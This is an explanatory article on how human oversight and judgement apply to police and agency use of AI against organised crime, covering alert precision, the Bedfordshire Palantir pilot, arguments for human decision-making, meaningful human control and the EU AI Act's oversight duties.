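# Human oversight and human judgement in the use of AI against organised crime

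## What does AI do in work against organised crime, and where do people decide?

Police forces, border agencies, banks and prosecutors use artificial intelligence (AI) software to search, sort, compare and summarise data in their work against organised crime. It finds links between suspects, translates seized messages, picks out suspicious payments and matches faces. Authorities that use it commonly promise that a person will check its output or make the decisions that follow. The value of that promise depends on where in a case people decide and how much the software has already determined by then.

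The United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2000, defines an organised criminal group but not organised crime itself. An organised criminal group is a structured group of three or more people that exists for a period of time and acts together to commit serious crimes for a financial or other material benefit. A crime is serious if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The group must be more than a chance gathering for one immediate offence, but its members need no formal roles and may come and go.

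Investigators cannot look up who belongs to an organised crime group, so they have to infer it from who phones whom, who shares a car or a flat and who sends money to whom. The traces often lie in several countries and languages. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024), a study of German police work, describes investigations that involve terabytes of photos, videos, text messages and voice messages. Police data is also scattered. Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, has spoken of 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems (Computer Weekly, *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*, 2026). There are too few people to read it all. According to an interview with the chief constable of Bedfordshire (The Spectator Australia, *Meet Britain's new RoboCops*, 2025), the average wait for digital forensics at the Metropolitan Police was 267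 days, and Bedfordshire, a small county north of London, had nearly 50 organised crime groups and half the detectives it needed.

### What goes in and what comes out

Europol, the EU's police agency, has published an overview of AI in policing that covers data analytics, digital forensics, computer vision, biometrics and generative AI. Europol also called machine translation crucial for cooperation between forces in different countries, as eucrim's *Spotlight Europol Report* summarises it. In work against organised crime the main uses are these:

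| Use | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Joining databases and charting networks | Crime reports, phone records, number-plate sightings, identity records | One profile per person and a chart of who has contact with whom |
| Sorting and translating seized messages | Texts, voice notes, photos and videos from phones and computers | A searchable or ranked selection, with transcripts and translations |
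| Flagging payments | Customer details and transactions | Alerts on payments or accounts that resemble money laundering |
| Screening passengers | Booking and travel-document data | Alerts on travellers who fit a watchlist entry or a risk pattern |
| Matching faces | A picture of an unknown person and a gallery of known ones | A list of candidates in order of similarity |
| Scoring people or places | Past offences, intelligence reports, times and locations | A number or rank for the risk of future crime |
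| Drafting and summarising with generative AI | Case files, messages, interview transcripts | A new text, such as a summary or the answer to an officer's question |

Joining databases is largely ordinary data engineering rather than AI. The software links a phone number in one system and a number plate in another to the same person, and an officer who doubts the link can check both records. A similarity score for two faces is harder to check because it comes with no explanation. An officer who cannot read Romanian cannot judge a translation from Romanian at all.

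The outputs also differ in how far they commit the police to a view of someone. A translated message is evidence whose meaning people can still dispute, whereas a risk score is already something like a verdict on a named person, and may concern a crime that nobody has committed. *Revealed* (Amin, 2026) cites internal documents in which Bedfordshire's force wanted profiles of suspects and also of people "about to commit a criminal offence". The difficulty with generative AI is that it produces new text, so a summary can omit the one message that mattered or contain a statement that appears in no file.

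### How much an alert proves

Most systems that single something out compute a score first. Someone at the supplier or in the police force sets a threshold, and every score above it produces an alert, which is an output that draws attention to a person, payment, message or object. Practitioners also call an alert a hit or a match. An alert on something the system was not looking for is a false positive. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system screens.

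An invented example makes the dependence plain. Police seize an archive of 100,000 messages, of which 100 concern a drug shipment, so the base rate is 0.1%. The system flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which makes 999 false positives. The analyst receives 1,089 alerts and 90 of them are right, a precision of about 8%. As a formula:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

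Here b is the base rate, s is the share of real targets that the system flags, and f is the share of everything else that it flags by mistake. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages had concerned shipments, the same software would have had a precision of about 91%. A supplier's claim that a system is "90% accurate" is therefore of little use to an officer judging whether a particular alert is correct.

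A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more relevant messages. Suppose the system now flags only 0.1% of the harmless messages, about 100, but finds 70 of the relevant ones instead of 90. Precision rises to about 41%, but 30 relevant messages stay in the archive unread. Whoever set the threshold made that trade-off for the whole investigation. The officer who later accepts or rejects individual alerts has no influence on it and will usually not know which messages fell below the threshold.

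### One file, from data to verdict

Brandner and Louban describe how a German case would ideally run with the help of digital technology. If the case concerns a suspected drug courier, for example, investigators decide that he deserves attention and apply to the public prosecutor for permission to monitor his phone and later to seize it. People thus make several decisions before any analysis begins, and those decisions determine what data the software receives.

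The phone goes to digital forensics. Analysts there copy its contents, choose the tools and search terms, and run the system, which flags forty messages about a "delivery". These are alerts. An analyst reads them, discards most and forwards a few to the investigators, who decide whether they amount to a lead. A lead justifies further inquiry but does not by itself prove anything or justify an arrest. The investigators may compare the dates with surveillance records, or ask a translator whether the word for the goods means furniture or is slang for cocaine.

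If the lead holds up, the investigators return to the prosecutor and ask for a coercive measure, an act of the state that restricts a person's rights, such as a search, an arrest or an account freeze. In Germany, a judge must decide on the prosecutor's application for an arrest warrant. The prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge. The court reaches the verdict, and investigators and analysts may have to explain their findings to it.

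The software formally decides nothing here, but it determines what people see. The analyst read forty messages out of perhaps sixty thousand, the investigators read what the analyst forwarded, and the prosecutor and the judge read a file that the investigators compiled. If the courier had written to his sister that the network was threatening him, and the system had ranked that message low, everyone who made a later decision could have worked with great care and still not known about it. The defence might find the message if it obtains the whole archive and has the means to search it. Checking alerts catches false positives but does little about omissions, which is a reason to ask who checks the selection as well as who approves the result.

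Brandner and Louban found that real cases are more complicated than this sequence. They drew on interviews from two German government-funded research projects. PEGASUS dealt with the analysis of mixed data in organised-crime cases, and its interviewees were investigators and data analysts. FAKE-ID dealt with AI that detects false or manipulated identities in video, and its interviewees included specialists in image and video evidence. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a process cannot finish without a person's decision. Brandner and Louban changed the phrase to "humans in the loops" because many people with different jobs deal with the technology and with one another at different points. Some police staff develop systems, others choose what to buy, continually adapt purchased products or fit them into existing work, and others use the results. Roles and lines of responsibility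 vary between federal states and between departments.

Interviewees describe a long "back and forth" between investigators and text or image specialists before they get usable results. Errors can easily enter along the way. Suspects mix languages and use code words, which automatic transcription or translation may get wrong, and the police then need an outside translator as well. Brandner and Louban ask who could oversee the AI in this process. Investigators often do not know enough about how the systems work. Analysts may understand the system but lack the details of the case, so they cannot tell how much a given output matters. Brandner and Louban suggest new posts that combine both kinds of knowledge, but doubt that these would be enough without wider changes, because they also found that the culture around errors needed improvement and that it was often unclear who was responsible for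 what.

This article is among the few pieces of direct evidence on organised-crime work, but it gives no number of interviewees and no error rates. It describes police work in 2024, when much of the AI was still being introduced. It supports the point that responsibility was unclear, but interviews of this kind can offer little evidence of how often errors got through as a result.

### Overseeing a system and deciding a case

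Public statements about AI in policing tend to conflate human oversight with human centrality. Human oversight means that people monitor a system while it is in use and can question, correct, override or stop it. Human centrality is a stronger requirement, under which people set the aims, weigh the evidence, make the decisions and answer for them, while the AI only assists. A police force can have oversight without centrality. For example, an officer may review every profile that a system produces and be able to delete any of them, but the system has still chosen whom to profile, and the officer only approves or rejects the results.

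Human oversight can be tight or loose. With a person in the loop, each output needs approval before it has any effect, as when a detective must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's software may hold payments automatically while a member of staff reviews them and releases some. The looser form makes a considerable difference to the customer, whose money is held until someone reviews the payment.

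Neither phrase specifies which loop it refers to. In the courier's case a person approved every step, so the analyst, the investigators, the prosecutor and the judge would each have counted as a "human in the loop", even if none of them had read anything beyond what the system selected.

### The Bedfordshire cash-machine case

A completed British investigation shows the same division of labour. Between February and December 2024, a Romanian gang operating from Luton, Bedfordshire, stole about £700,000 from cash machines at 51 locations. Its members used electronic devices to get past the machines' security and made more than 3,300 withdrawals, mostly late at night, with lookouts nearby. Nine men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud and to launder money. In March 2026, after the last two men were sentenced, ROCU, the website of the regional police units for organised crime, reported that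 the prison terms totalled more than 25 years. Individual terms ranged from 18 months to four and a half years.

Bedfordshire Police had by then become the first British force to try Project Nectar, a pilot of Foundry, software from the American data company Palantir. Foundry combines records from separate police systems in a single view. A second unit in the pilot, the East Midlands Special Operations Unit, explained on ROCU in July 2025 that staff would otherwise gather this data by hand, and that the platform also uses AI to summarise and translate. *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled* (Wilding, Clugston and Milmo) describes a police memo listing 11 types of specially protected information that Nectar could access, including race, political opinions, religion and sex life.

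The detectives' work is well documented. According to the BBC's *Gang jailed for stealing £700k from cash machines*, the inquiry began when reports of fraud came in, so no algorithm discovered the gang. The Eastern Region Special Operations Unit, which seven forces run jointly, led the investigation. Officers made five arrests in December 2024, some of them at Luton Airport as suspects tried to leave the country. They seized chipboards programmed to manipulate cash machines, and a cash machine that the gang had bought from China, apparently to develop new methods. In July 2025 they searched 18 addresses around Bacau in Romania with the local police, Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Two more people were arrested there and then extradited to Britain. After the sentencing was complete, Detective Inspector Dan Barker credited "extensive work both here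 and overseas" for tracing the gang's movements and linking the withdrawals. The police notice that quotes him does not mention Palantir or AI.

The software's role is known mainly from an article in the British newspaper the Observer, which the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 summarised. According to this account, Foundry compared phone data, camera footage, number plates and identity documents and helped to identify more than 120 offences. Investigators would previously have had to search over 80 databases. Foundry also transcribed and translated the men's conversations, including Romanian slang. These are the joining and translating tasks from the table above, and they are large in a case with thousands of withdrawals. Digi24's claim that AI did practically all the work cannot be right, because the case also involved arrests, searches and extraditions. Its statement that the investigation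 took weeks instead of months can apply at most to the data analysis, since fifteen months passed between the first arrests and the last sentence, and Barker called the operation long-running.

Trevor Rodenhurst, Bedfordshire's chief constable, made a narrower claim: he was not sure that the police would have charged all nine men without AI. That is plausible, since seeing phone, car and camera data together would help link each man to particular thefts. But Rodenhurst brought the software in, and nobody repeated the investigation without it to compare the results. All nine men pleaded guilty, so no trial examined how the links were made.

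Neither Wilding and colleagues' report nor Digi24's gives a date for when Bedfordshire Police began using Foundry on the gang's data. The force told Wilding and colleagues, at what it called "very early stages" of Nectar, that the system was not yet in use for criminal investigations. It was then using the system for tasks such as Clare's Law, which lets people find out whether a partner has a history of violence. The police may have first used Foundry on the gang's data after the first arrests.

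Digi24 also reports that Bedfordshire Police estimates the software gives it the equivalent of 54 additional full-time officers. Without giving a source, it says that time spent on profiles of suspects fell by 80% and on charts of criminal associations by 75%. Palantir reports an 85% reduction in the time for checks under Clare's Law, which is ordinary policing and has little to do with organised crime. These figures all come from parties with an interest in the project or have no named source. There has been little outside scrutiny so far. The consultancy Accenture is auditing part of the Bedfordshire pilot, but Computer Weekly points out that Accenture recently announced a global partnership with Palantir. The force responded that it is also evaluating the project internally and that an ethics panel of police officials and academics scrutinises its use of AI.

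Police units that tried the software reached different conclusions. In September 2026 Amin reported that the East Midlands unit had decided not to continue, which ended the involvement of five forces. The unit cited funding and an assessment of what the project would deliver, but gave no details. Bedfordshire, which has spent £3.6 million on Nectar according to the procurement analysts Tussell, is staying with Palantir. Clark, in *Palantir adds three UK police forces to its beat with £10.1M deal*, reports a five-year contract for Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire.

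Both units promised that people would remain in charge. The East Midlands unit spoke of "a real person always in the decision-making loop". Rodenhurst told The Spectator Australia that a human being still takes every decision, and that officers who want to act on the system's answer must review all the underlying case files and be sure that the answer is true. This standard is demanding and close to human centrality, because officers must weigh the evidence and not merely the summary. But thousands of WhatsApp messages take just as long to read once the software has summarised them, so the more closely officers follow Rodenhurst's rule, the less time the software saves. An estimate of 54 extra officers would have to account for this checking, and Digi24 does not report whether it does. Officers also need to know what they are checking for. The force's press officer had not known that generative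 systems can invent content, which is called hallucination, and he laughed when the interviewer asked about it.

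## Why should a human judge the case at all?

Going back to the case files, as Rodenhurst requires, takes time, and a police force needs a good reason to do it. O'Flaherty, then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, said in *AI in policing*, a speech at a Europol conference in October 2025, that AI can make communities safer and fairer, but that machines must never run high-risk applications entirely on their own. He added that AI is prone to error and that people are tempted to trust it. If error were the only concern, the case for human judgement would weaken every time the software improved. There are four other arguments for human judgement, and most of them do not depend on how accurate the software is.

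### Suspicion of this person

1. The state may use a coercive measure against someone only if it has grounds to suspect that particular person.
2. Membership of a statistical group, such as people who pay cash for one-way tickets, indicates how often similar people offend. It does not show what this person did.
3. Therefore group membership cannot justify a coercive measure, and someone must first find facts about the person.

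Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) relies on this distinction. It uses "risk profiling" to mean assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule, without a concrete suspicion that a specific person has done so. The term does not cover a description of a suspect or a mismatch between the wages an employer reports and those an employee declares.

One objection is that all evidence relies on generalisations. A detective who finds scales and hundreds of small plastic bags in a flat infers drug dealing from what people with such things usually do. The legal scholars Sonja Starr and Frederick Schauer, whom Amnesty International cites, accept that government could hardly function without statistical generalisations. A more plausible distinction than certainty versus probability is therefore between traces of a person's own conduct and features the person would have anyway.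 The scales are in the flat because somebody put them there, whereas a traveller's age and nationality would be the same if he had never broken a law. Amnesty International draws a similar contrast in fraud detection. A bank compares a card payment with that cardholder's usual places and times, while a benefits office may compare a household with an administrative norm for the whole population, so the anomalies it flags are often just demographic differences.

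This line is harder to draw in organised crime cases because belonging to the group can be part of the offence. Calling a trafficker twenty times is certainly a person's own conduct, but the caller may be an accomplice or the trafficker's sister. A chart of contacts shows both in the same way, so an investigator needs the content of the calls or other facts to tell them apart.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out certain grounds for suspicion and does not show that a human must find the better ones. For example, software can find a message in which a man agrees to a handover, which is a fact about that man. The argument supports a human role only if someone must also check what an alert is based on. That requirement is reasonable for risk scores, which often combine conduct with group features, because an officer who sees only the total cannot separate the two.

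### Reasons for the use of force

1. The state owes reasons to anyone against whom it uses force, and those reasons must come from someone who can listen to an objection and change the decision.
2. A scoring system produces a number and cannot take account of an objection for which its inputs have no place.
3. Therefore a person must decide on the use of force.

A simple scoring formula can be easier to explain than an officer's decision, because it lists the exact weight of every factor, whereas an officer may act on a hunch and think of a respectable reason only afterwards. A generative system can write a fluent justification for a score and revise it when someone objects, but the justification may not describe what produced the score. The officer's account may be unreliable too, but a lawyer can question the officer in court and a judge can reject the answer.

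The argument is also weaker for minor measures. Suppose a bank's software freezes a payment and releases it as soon as the customer uploads an invoice. The customer may well prefer this to waiting three days for a member of staff. An arrest is different because nobody can design a form that anticipates every answer a suspect might give, such as that his brother used the phone or that the "furniture" in the messages really was furniture.

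Secret measures are the hardest case. Police who tap a phone cannot tell its owner why beforehand, so a prosecutor or judge has to think of the objections the owner would have made. The owner can object only later, and only with enough information. An officer whose only explanation is that the system flagged someone gives that person nothing to dispute. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties organisation Liberty, calls for a right to be told about AI-assisted decisions and to receive enough information to challenge them.

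### Context and changing methods

1. The meaning of what people do depends on circumstances that the data often omit.
2. A pattern learned from past cases describes past methods, and criminal groups change their methods to avoid detection.
3. Therefore people must interpret what the software finds and look for what its developers did not anticipate.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of the missing circumstance in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The courier's message to his sister about threats from the network is a circumstance of this kind. It changes how his deliveries should be interpreted, and a pattern based on travel and phone records would not contain it.

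The Scientific Advisory Board of the Dutch National Police reached a similar view of prediction in 2025. According to Amnesty International, the board found that human behaviour depends strongly on context and that it is unclear which variables matter in a given setting. It advised the police to stop pursuing applications that predict individual criminal behaviour and to say so publicly. The police leadership called the advice understandable but rejected it, saying the police could not ignore developments in AI. This is a reason to study the technology, but it does not resolve the board's doubts about whether such predictions work.

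There is less evidence that human judgement helps when gangs change their methods. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, point out that pattern recognition relies on regularity, which can lead police to pay too little attention to rarer crimes. The Luton gang's purchase of a cash machine suggests that at least some groups have the money and patience to experiment, but it does not show that gangs study police software, or that detectives notice a new method sooner than software does. Detectives, like software, learn from past cases. Developers can also retrain a model or build one that flags anything unusual, and may do so faster than a police force changes its habits.

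This argument is therefore a claim about performance, and tests could refute it for a particular task. It is also easy to abuse, since an officer who dislikes a result can always find something special about the case. Meehl himself thought that people should overrule a good formula only rarely.

### Someone to answer for the decision

1. When the state wrongly searches, arrests or ruins someone, somebody must explain what happened, take the blame and help to put it right.
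2. Software cannot take blame or make amends.
3. Therefore a person must stand behind every decision.

Liberty demands a named, accountable human behind every AI-assisted decision, and clear consequences for misuse. However, the premises show only that a person must answer for the decision, not that the same person must have judged the case. A police force could name a superintendent to answer for ten thousand automatic alerts without her having seen any of them. If she had no power over the system, she would be in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

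Adensamer and Klausner argue for more attention to the responsibility of organisations and to the rights of employees who have to work with these systems. On that view, naming a responsible person is a poor substitute for testing the systems an organisation buys. The need for someone to answer for mistakes is a reason to have a human judge the case only if that person has enough control to prevent them.

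### The record of human judgement

The arguments from context and from reasons both assume that people judge reasonably well, but research since the mid-twentieth century has given reason to doubt this. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that contains the broken leg example, Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and simple statistical methods predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime after parole. In nearly all of them, the statistical method did as well as the professionals or better. One explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer can vary with mood, fatigue and the previous case.

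The best-known modern comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), concerns ordinary criminal cases in New York City. Judges there decided whether defendants should await trial in jail, and had to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its risk ranking. With the same number of people in jail, missed court appearances would have fallen by up to about 25%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

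Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by using differences between judges. Some release many more defendants than others, so lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom strict judges would have jailed. The result is still a simulation of a policy that no court had followed.

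More recent software has not always done so well. According to a 2018 study that Adensamer and Klausner cite, COMPAS, a program that courts in several American states use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was no fairer or more accurate than predictions by people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Amnesty International quotes Starr's judgement that statistical tools for sentencing were "only modestly better than a coin toss". Neither people nor statistics always do better, so a police force has to compare them on the task it wants the software to do.

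In bail cases, the court records whether each released defendant returns, so both judges and developers can learn from their errors. Police looking for couriers learn only about the ones they catch, and a courier who gets through remains in the data as an innocent traveller. The bail result therefore gives little reason to expect that software can rank unknown couriers well, and no reason to expect that detectives can.

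The other common criticism of human judgement is that it is biased. Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of individual officials from the "wholesale bias" of one system that everyone uses. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. If the caseworker handles twelve cases a day for 250 working days a year, this bias affects about 3,000 people a year. If thirty offices with ten caseworkers each have to use a system with the same bias, it can affect up to 900,000.

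Comparing the two figures is somewhat misleading, because one describes a single biased person and the other a system that replaces 300 people. If each of the 300 caseworkers were biased, 900,000 people a year would also meet a biased official. But officials' biases differ, so someone whom one official treats unfairly may get a fairer hearing from the next, while a system with a uniform bias disadvantages the same people in every office. In a criminal case, the prosecutor may notice a detective's prejudice, but if both rely on the same biased ranking, they start from the same error.

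Bias in the uniform system is easier to measure than bias in people, because an auditor can run thousands of test cases through the system overnight, and one correction helps everyone. Human biases are also less scattered than the eyebrow example suggests. Officers who train together and patrol the same districts may share a prejudice, and software that learns from their records can reproduce it. The bias then remains whether the software or the officers judge the case.

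Even good human judges struggle with volume. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking records to the police, and Adensamer and Klausner cite a 2019 figure of almost 24 million entries for Austria alone. At five seconds per entry, one person working full-time would need more than fifteen years to read them. If a rule required people to read every entry, in practice most would go unread, or officers would choose some by keyword or hunch. Those methods also select people for attention, usually without any record of how they were chosen.

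### Amnesty's objection to the human reviewer

Amnesty International does not think human review makes risk profiling acceptable. It wants states to ban the practice in law enforcement, migration and social security. The announcement of its report, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), says the ban should apply "even when humans make the final decisions".

The main reason is that a profile selects people before a human reviews their cases. Suppose a profile picks 500 air passengers for questioning, mostly of one nationality, and careful officers release 495 of them. The officers have prevented 495 wrongful arrests, but they have still questioned 500 people, most of whom would have been left alone if they had held another passport. The five discoveries then enter the records as evidence that the profile works. Nobody questioned the other passengers, so the records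 show no comparable discoveries among them, and the next version of the profile may target the same nationality even more. Amnesty International adds that reviewers tend to defer to a system's output or lack the time to examine it, and that it has documented officials who could not override what they regarded as a clear error.

If the selection itself is unjust, a later review cannot make it just, however well the reviewer works. The argument's disputed premise is that risk profiling in these fields is always unjust. Amnesty International bases this claim on human rights law and a survey of 133 peer-reviewed publications, and says it also sought out more favourable research and experts. Its conclusion is still the legal opinion of a campaigning organisation. The systems named in its announcement were used for Danish and Dutch benefits, French residence permits and Australian debt recovery,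 not for organised crime.

As an alternative, Amnesty International proposes random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being checked. A Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism recommended the same in May 2026 and found little convincing evidence that profiling is more efficient. Random checks work reasonably well for finding common errors in benefit claims but poorly for finding rare offenders. If one traveller in 10,000 is a courier, officers would have to search an average of 10,000 people for each courier they find.

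A police force could reply that its profile finds one courier in every 500 searches and so spares thousands of innocent people. If independent tests confirmed that figure, the reply would have some force. Amnesty International would still reject it, because it holds that a higher detection rate cannot justify unequal treatment of marginalised groups. This disagreement is moral, and more accurate software would not settle it.

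The proposed ban would still allow much of the work against organised crime. Searching a man's messages for evidence of a delivery is not risk profiling in Amnesty International's sense if investigators already have a concrete suspicion against him. But the ban would apply to software that scores people on how likely they are to join a gang, even if a detective reviewed every score.

### Tracking and tracing

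Both objections suggest that a person's presence alone is not enough, and philosophers have tried to define what would make human control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes up a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people had demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it. The paper draws on work about free will, in which a person controls an action partly because the action responds to reasons.

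The abstract of *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* states two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

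A hypothetical example shows what the conditions require. A police unit has 2,000 names from messages seized from a criminal network. Software ranks the people by how closely they resemble convicted couriers, based on their short trips abroad, use of prepaid phones, calls to known members and home district. The unit puts the top twenty under surveillance.

The unit can test tracking by changing a fact and checking whether the ranking changes as it should. The woman in seventh place travels often because she looks after her father abroad. If an investigator enters this and her place stays the same, the ranking does not respond to a reason that matters. If a man rises forty places because he has moved to a poorer district, the ranking responds to an irrelevant fact. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so the unit could improve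 it by removing the home district and adding a field for innocent explanations. An officer who takes the woman off the list also improves tracking, because the condition in *Meaningful human control* applies to people and software together. But the officer checks only the top twenty, so mistakes further down the list remain.

The unit must also decide whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates the argument that a system should respond to the reasons that ought to guide its users, not just to whatever motivates them. A ranking that puts careless teenage couriers first fails this tracking condition if the purpose of the investigation is to reach the organisers, even if it gives the unit the quick arrests it wants for its annual figures.

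The tracing condition requires someone who understands both how the ranking works and what surveillance would mean for the people ranked. The investigators and analysts in Brandner and Louban's study often each had only half of this knowledge. Five such people could each approve a name without any of them meeting the condition. But one suitable person is enough to meet it, and that person might be an engineer at the supplier with no say in the investigation. In later work, discussed in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reduce this problem by treating the whole chain from developer to government user as the system that people must control. That chain includes whoever chose the software and whoever decided to watch twenty people instead of fifty.

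Meaningful human control does not require a person to judge every case. The courier ranking could meet both conditions even if nobody approves each place on the list, and having a person approve every place may provide very little control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that involving a person guarantees nothing if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human capacity. The account can also accommodate Amnesty International's objection. If equal treatment is one of the reasons the ranking must respect, a ranking that puts people under surveillance for where they live fails the tracking condition, however carefully officers review the result.

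### Which steps need a person

The arguments reserve different parts of an investigation for people:

| Argument | Steps for people | Steps open to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of this person | Checking what an alert is based on before it supports a coercive measure | Searching and linking the records of people already under concrete suspicion |
| Reasons for the use of force | Authorising searches, arrests and long account freezes, and hearing the reply | Analysis before the measure, and the release of brief holds on payments |
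| Context and changing methods | Interpreting slang, motives and relationships, and looking beyond the alerts | Stable, repetitive tasks in which tests show that software does better |
| Someone to answer for the decision | Choosing the system, setting its threshold and being able to stop it | Individual outputs, if the person who answers for them has real control |
| Amnesty's objection to profiling | Deciding on individual grounds whom to investigate, or drawing people at random | Checks for factual discrepancies, but no scoring of people by group probability |

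These arguments allow software to translate the courier's messages or sort them for the analyst, although the argument from context requires a person to interpret the slang. On almost any of these views, a person should decide whether to arrest him. The main dispute is over whether software should rank people before the police have grounds to suspect them individually. Software saves the most labour at that stage, but the police can seldom find out whom it missed, and a reviewer arrives too late to undo an unfair selection. A police force that wants to rank people in this way has to justify how the software selects them, because having an officer check the results doesn't justify the selection.

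## What do the law and police rules require of the human?

Rodenhurst's rule that officers must return to the case files before they act is stricter than most of the law. European and national rules usually require that someone can question or stop a system, or that a person takes a real part in a decision. Only a few require a human to make the judgement. Other rules forbid certain ways of selecting people, even if a person checks the results thoroughly.

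### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets special duties for high-risk systems. These include many that police use on people, such as face recognition at a distance, software that estimates how likely someone is to offend, software that assesses the reliability of evidence, and profiling during an investigation. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour or movements. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If Bedfordshire were in the EU, Palantir would normally be the provider of Foundry and the police force its deployer.

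Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
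- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The Act mentions only the first of these, over-reliance on an output. All five items are abilities, and Article 14 does not require the overseer to use them on every alert. These abilities also would not have shown the analyst the courier's message to his sister.

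Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Someone overseeing a ranking, for example, must understand how it works and be able to take names off it. The Act sets no limit on how many alerts one overseer may handle and no minimum time for each. A police force could therefore give a trained officer 1,089 alerts to clear in one morning and claim to comply, although the duty to support overseers would give a court some reason to disagree.

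For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition at a distance, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. A recital in the Act's non-binding introduction allows one of them to be the person operating the system. How much the second check helps depends on how independent their judgements are. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms one false match in five. Both would confirm one in twenty-five if their mistakes were independent, but still one in five if the second officer followed the first.

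EU or national law may drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force cannot grant itself this exception. The Act leaves that decision to legislatures, even though a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest.

Much of the software used against organised crime is not high-risk under the Act. The Act's list does not include translation, and Article 6 exempts listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. These duties would therefore usually not apply to a tool that translates the courier's messages. The list also does not cover a bank's search for suspicious payments, which money-laundering law governs.

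### Searching recordings for a face

Under Article 26, police who search recorded images for a suspect or a convicted person must obtain authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the data linked to it.

Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. An officer with a camera image of an unknown man emptying a cash machine could run the first search without authorisation, but would need it to trace the same man through a month of railway station recordings. Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person.

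Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of a match in such a search. They therefore cannot arrest someone on the match alone, but the Act does not specify how much more they need. A second officer who compares the same two pictures and agrees with the software adds a human opinion but no new evidence.

### Selections that no reviewer can make lawful

Article 5 bans police from using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The recitals give nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

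This comes close to the argument from individual suspicion, because the police must have facts before they use the software. But the word "solely" makes the ban much narrower than the one Amnesty International wants. The ranking of 2,000 names by resemblance to convicted couriers is a borderline case. The names came from a criminal network's messages. If a man discusses a handover in those messages, that is a fact linked to a crime. There may be no such fact about a courier's sister who appears in the same archive, and the software would then be rating her on her travel, phone and district. The police would have to show what they already knew about each person when they ran the ranking.

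The recitals also say that the ban does not cover predictions of where customs officers might find drugs or other illicit goods, for example those based on known trafficking routes. A port authority may therefore use methods to score containers that the police may not use to score people.

Law enforcement may use live face recognition in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes trafficking in people, drugs and weapons, and participation in a criminal organisation involved in a listed offence. It does not include fraud or money laundering, the offences the Luton gang admitted, so police in an EU country could not have used live face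 recognition to search for those men for those offences.

Even for a listed crime, police may use facial recognition cameras only if national law permits it. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency the police may apply for approval within 24 hours instead. The most important human decision under this rule therefore belongs to someone outside the investigation.

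### What applies now

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including those in law enforcement.

| Rule | Main demand on people | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No prediction of crime from profiling alone; outside approval for live face recognition | Since 2 February 2025 |
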